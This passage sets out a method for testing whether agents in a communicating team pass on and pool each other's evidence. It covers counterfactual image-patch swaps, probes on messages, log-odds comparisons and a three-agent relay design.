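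For the digit agents, the researcher needs a pair of images that differ mainly where A is looking. Many 4s and 9s have similar stems but different tops. In the first run, A sees the open top of a 4 while B sees the stem. In the second, A sees the closed top of a 9 that fits the same stem, and B sees exactly the same patches as before. Both agents repeat their recorded moves, so the change can reach B only through A's messages. A patch that A sees in step $t$ affects the message that B reads in step $t+1$. If B's messages change before then, there is a mistake in the setup.

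A reference classifier predicts the change. It should take both agents' patches together as input, because the patches show the same person's handwriting. Classifying them separately and adding the results would count some of the evidence twice. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes the same problem for Bayesian updates on related observations. A probe then converts B's messages into probabilities, and the researcher compares the log-odds of 9 against 4 in the two runs. The test works best while the agents are still unsure, because log-odds become extreme and unreliable near certainty.

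The probe may be imperfect, and B may be conservative even about its own evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that the same evidence moved some language models about three times as far as others. To account for both possibilities, the researcher should also change one of B's own patches and compute the same ratio. If B's messages shift by 0.8 of the predicted amount for its own evidence and 0.4 for A's, B gives A's evidence half the weight of its own.

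The size of the shift can also show whether A sends its full belief or only its best guess. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* derives how far a bare answer should move a listener. According to this analysis (2026), if a source is right with probability $r$ and spreads its errors evenly over the other $K-1$ answers, the log-odds of its answer against any other should rise by

$$\log\frac{r}{1-r} + \log(K-1)$$

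For ten digits and a source that is right 80% of the time, this is 3.58, which multiplies the odds by 36. A message that gives only A's best guess should have this effect however sure A was. If the messages also convey A's confidence, B's shift should be larger when A has seen a clear 9 than when it has seen a doubtful one.

In a team of two, a ratio near zero is hard to interpret because B may use A's evidence but leave it out of its messages, which only A reads. The researcher should therefore check whether B's own prediction shifted. A better test places B in a line between A and a third agent, C. C never hears from A directly, so it can learn A's evidence only if B relays it. B has to send the same message to both neighbours, so it cannot leave A's evidence out for A alone. The team should train in this arrangement, since a code learned over one set of links may fail over another.

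A ratio of 1 in such a team would show that B relays A's evidence at full strength, but B might still be forwarding that evidence separately from its own. The researcher can test this by changing both agents' evidence in opposite directions. If A reads "room A" and B reads "room B", the pooled odds are even, and swapping the two readings keeps them even. A message that conveys the pooled belief should therefore stay nearly the same after the swap, while one that lists each agent's reading separately should change about as much as it does after any other change to the readings.
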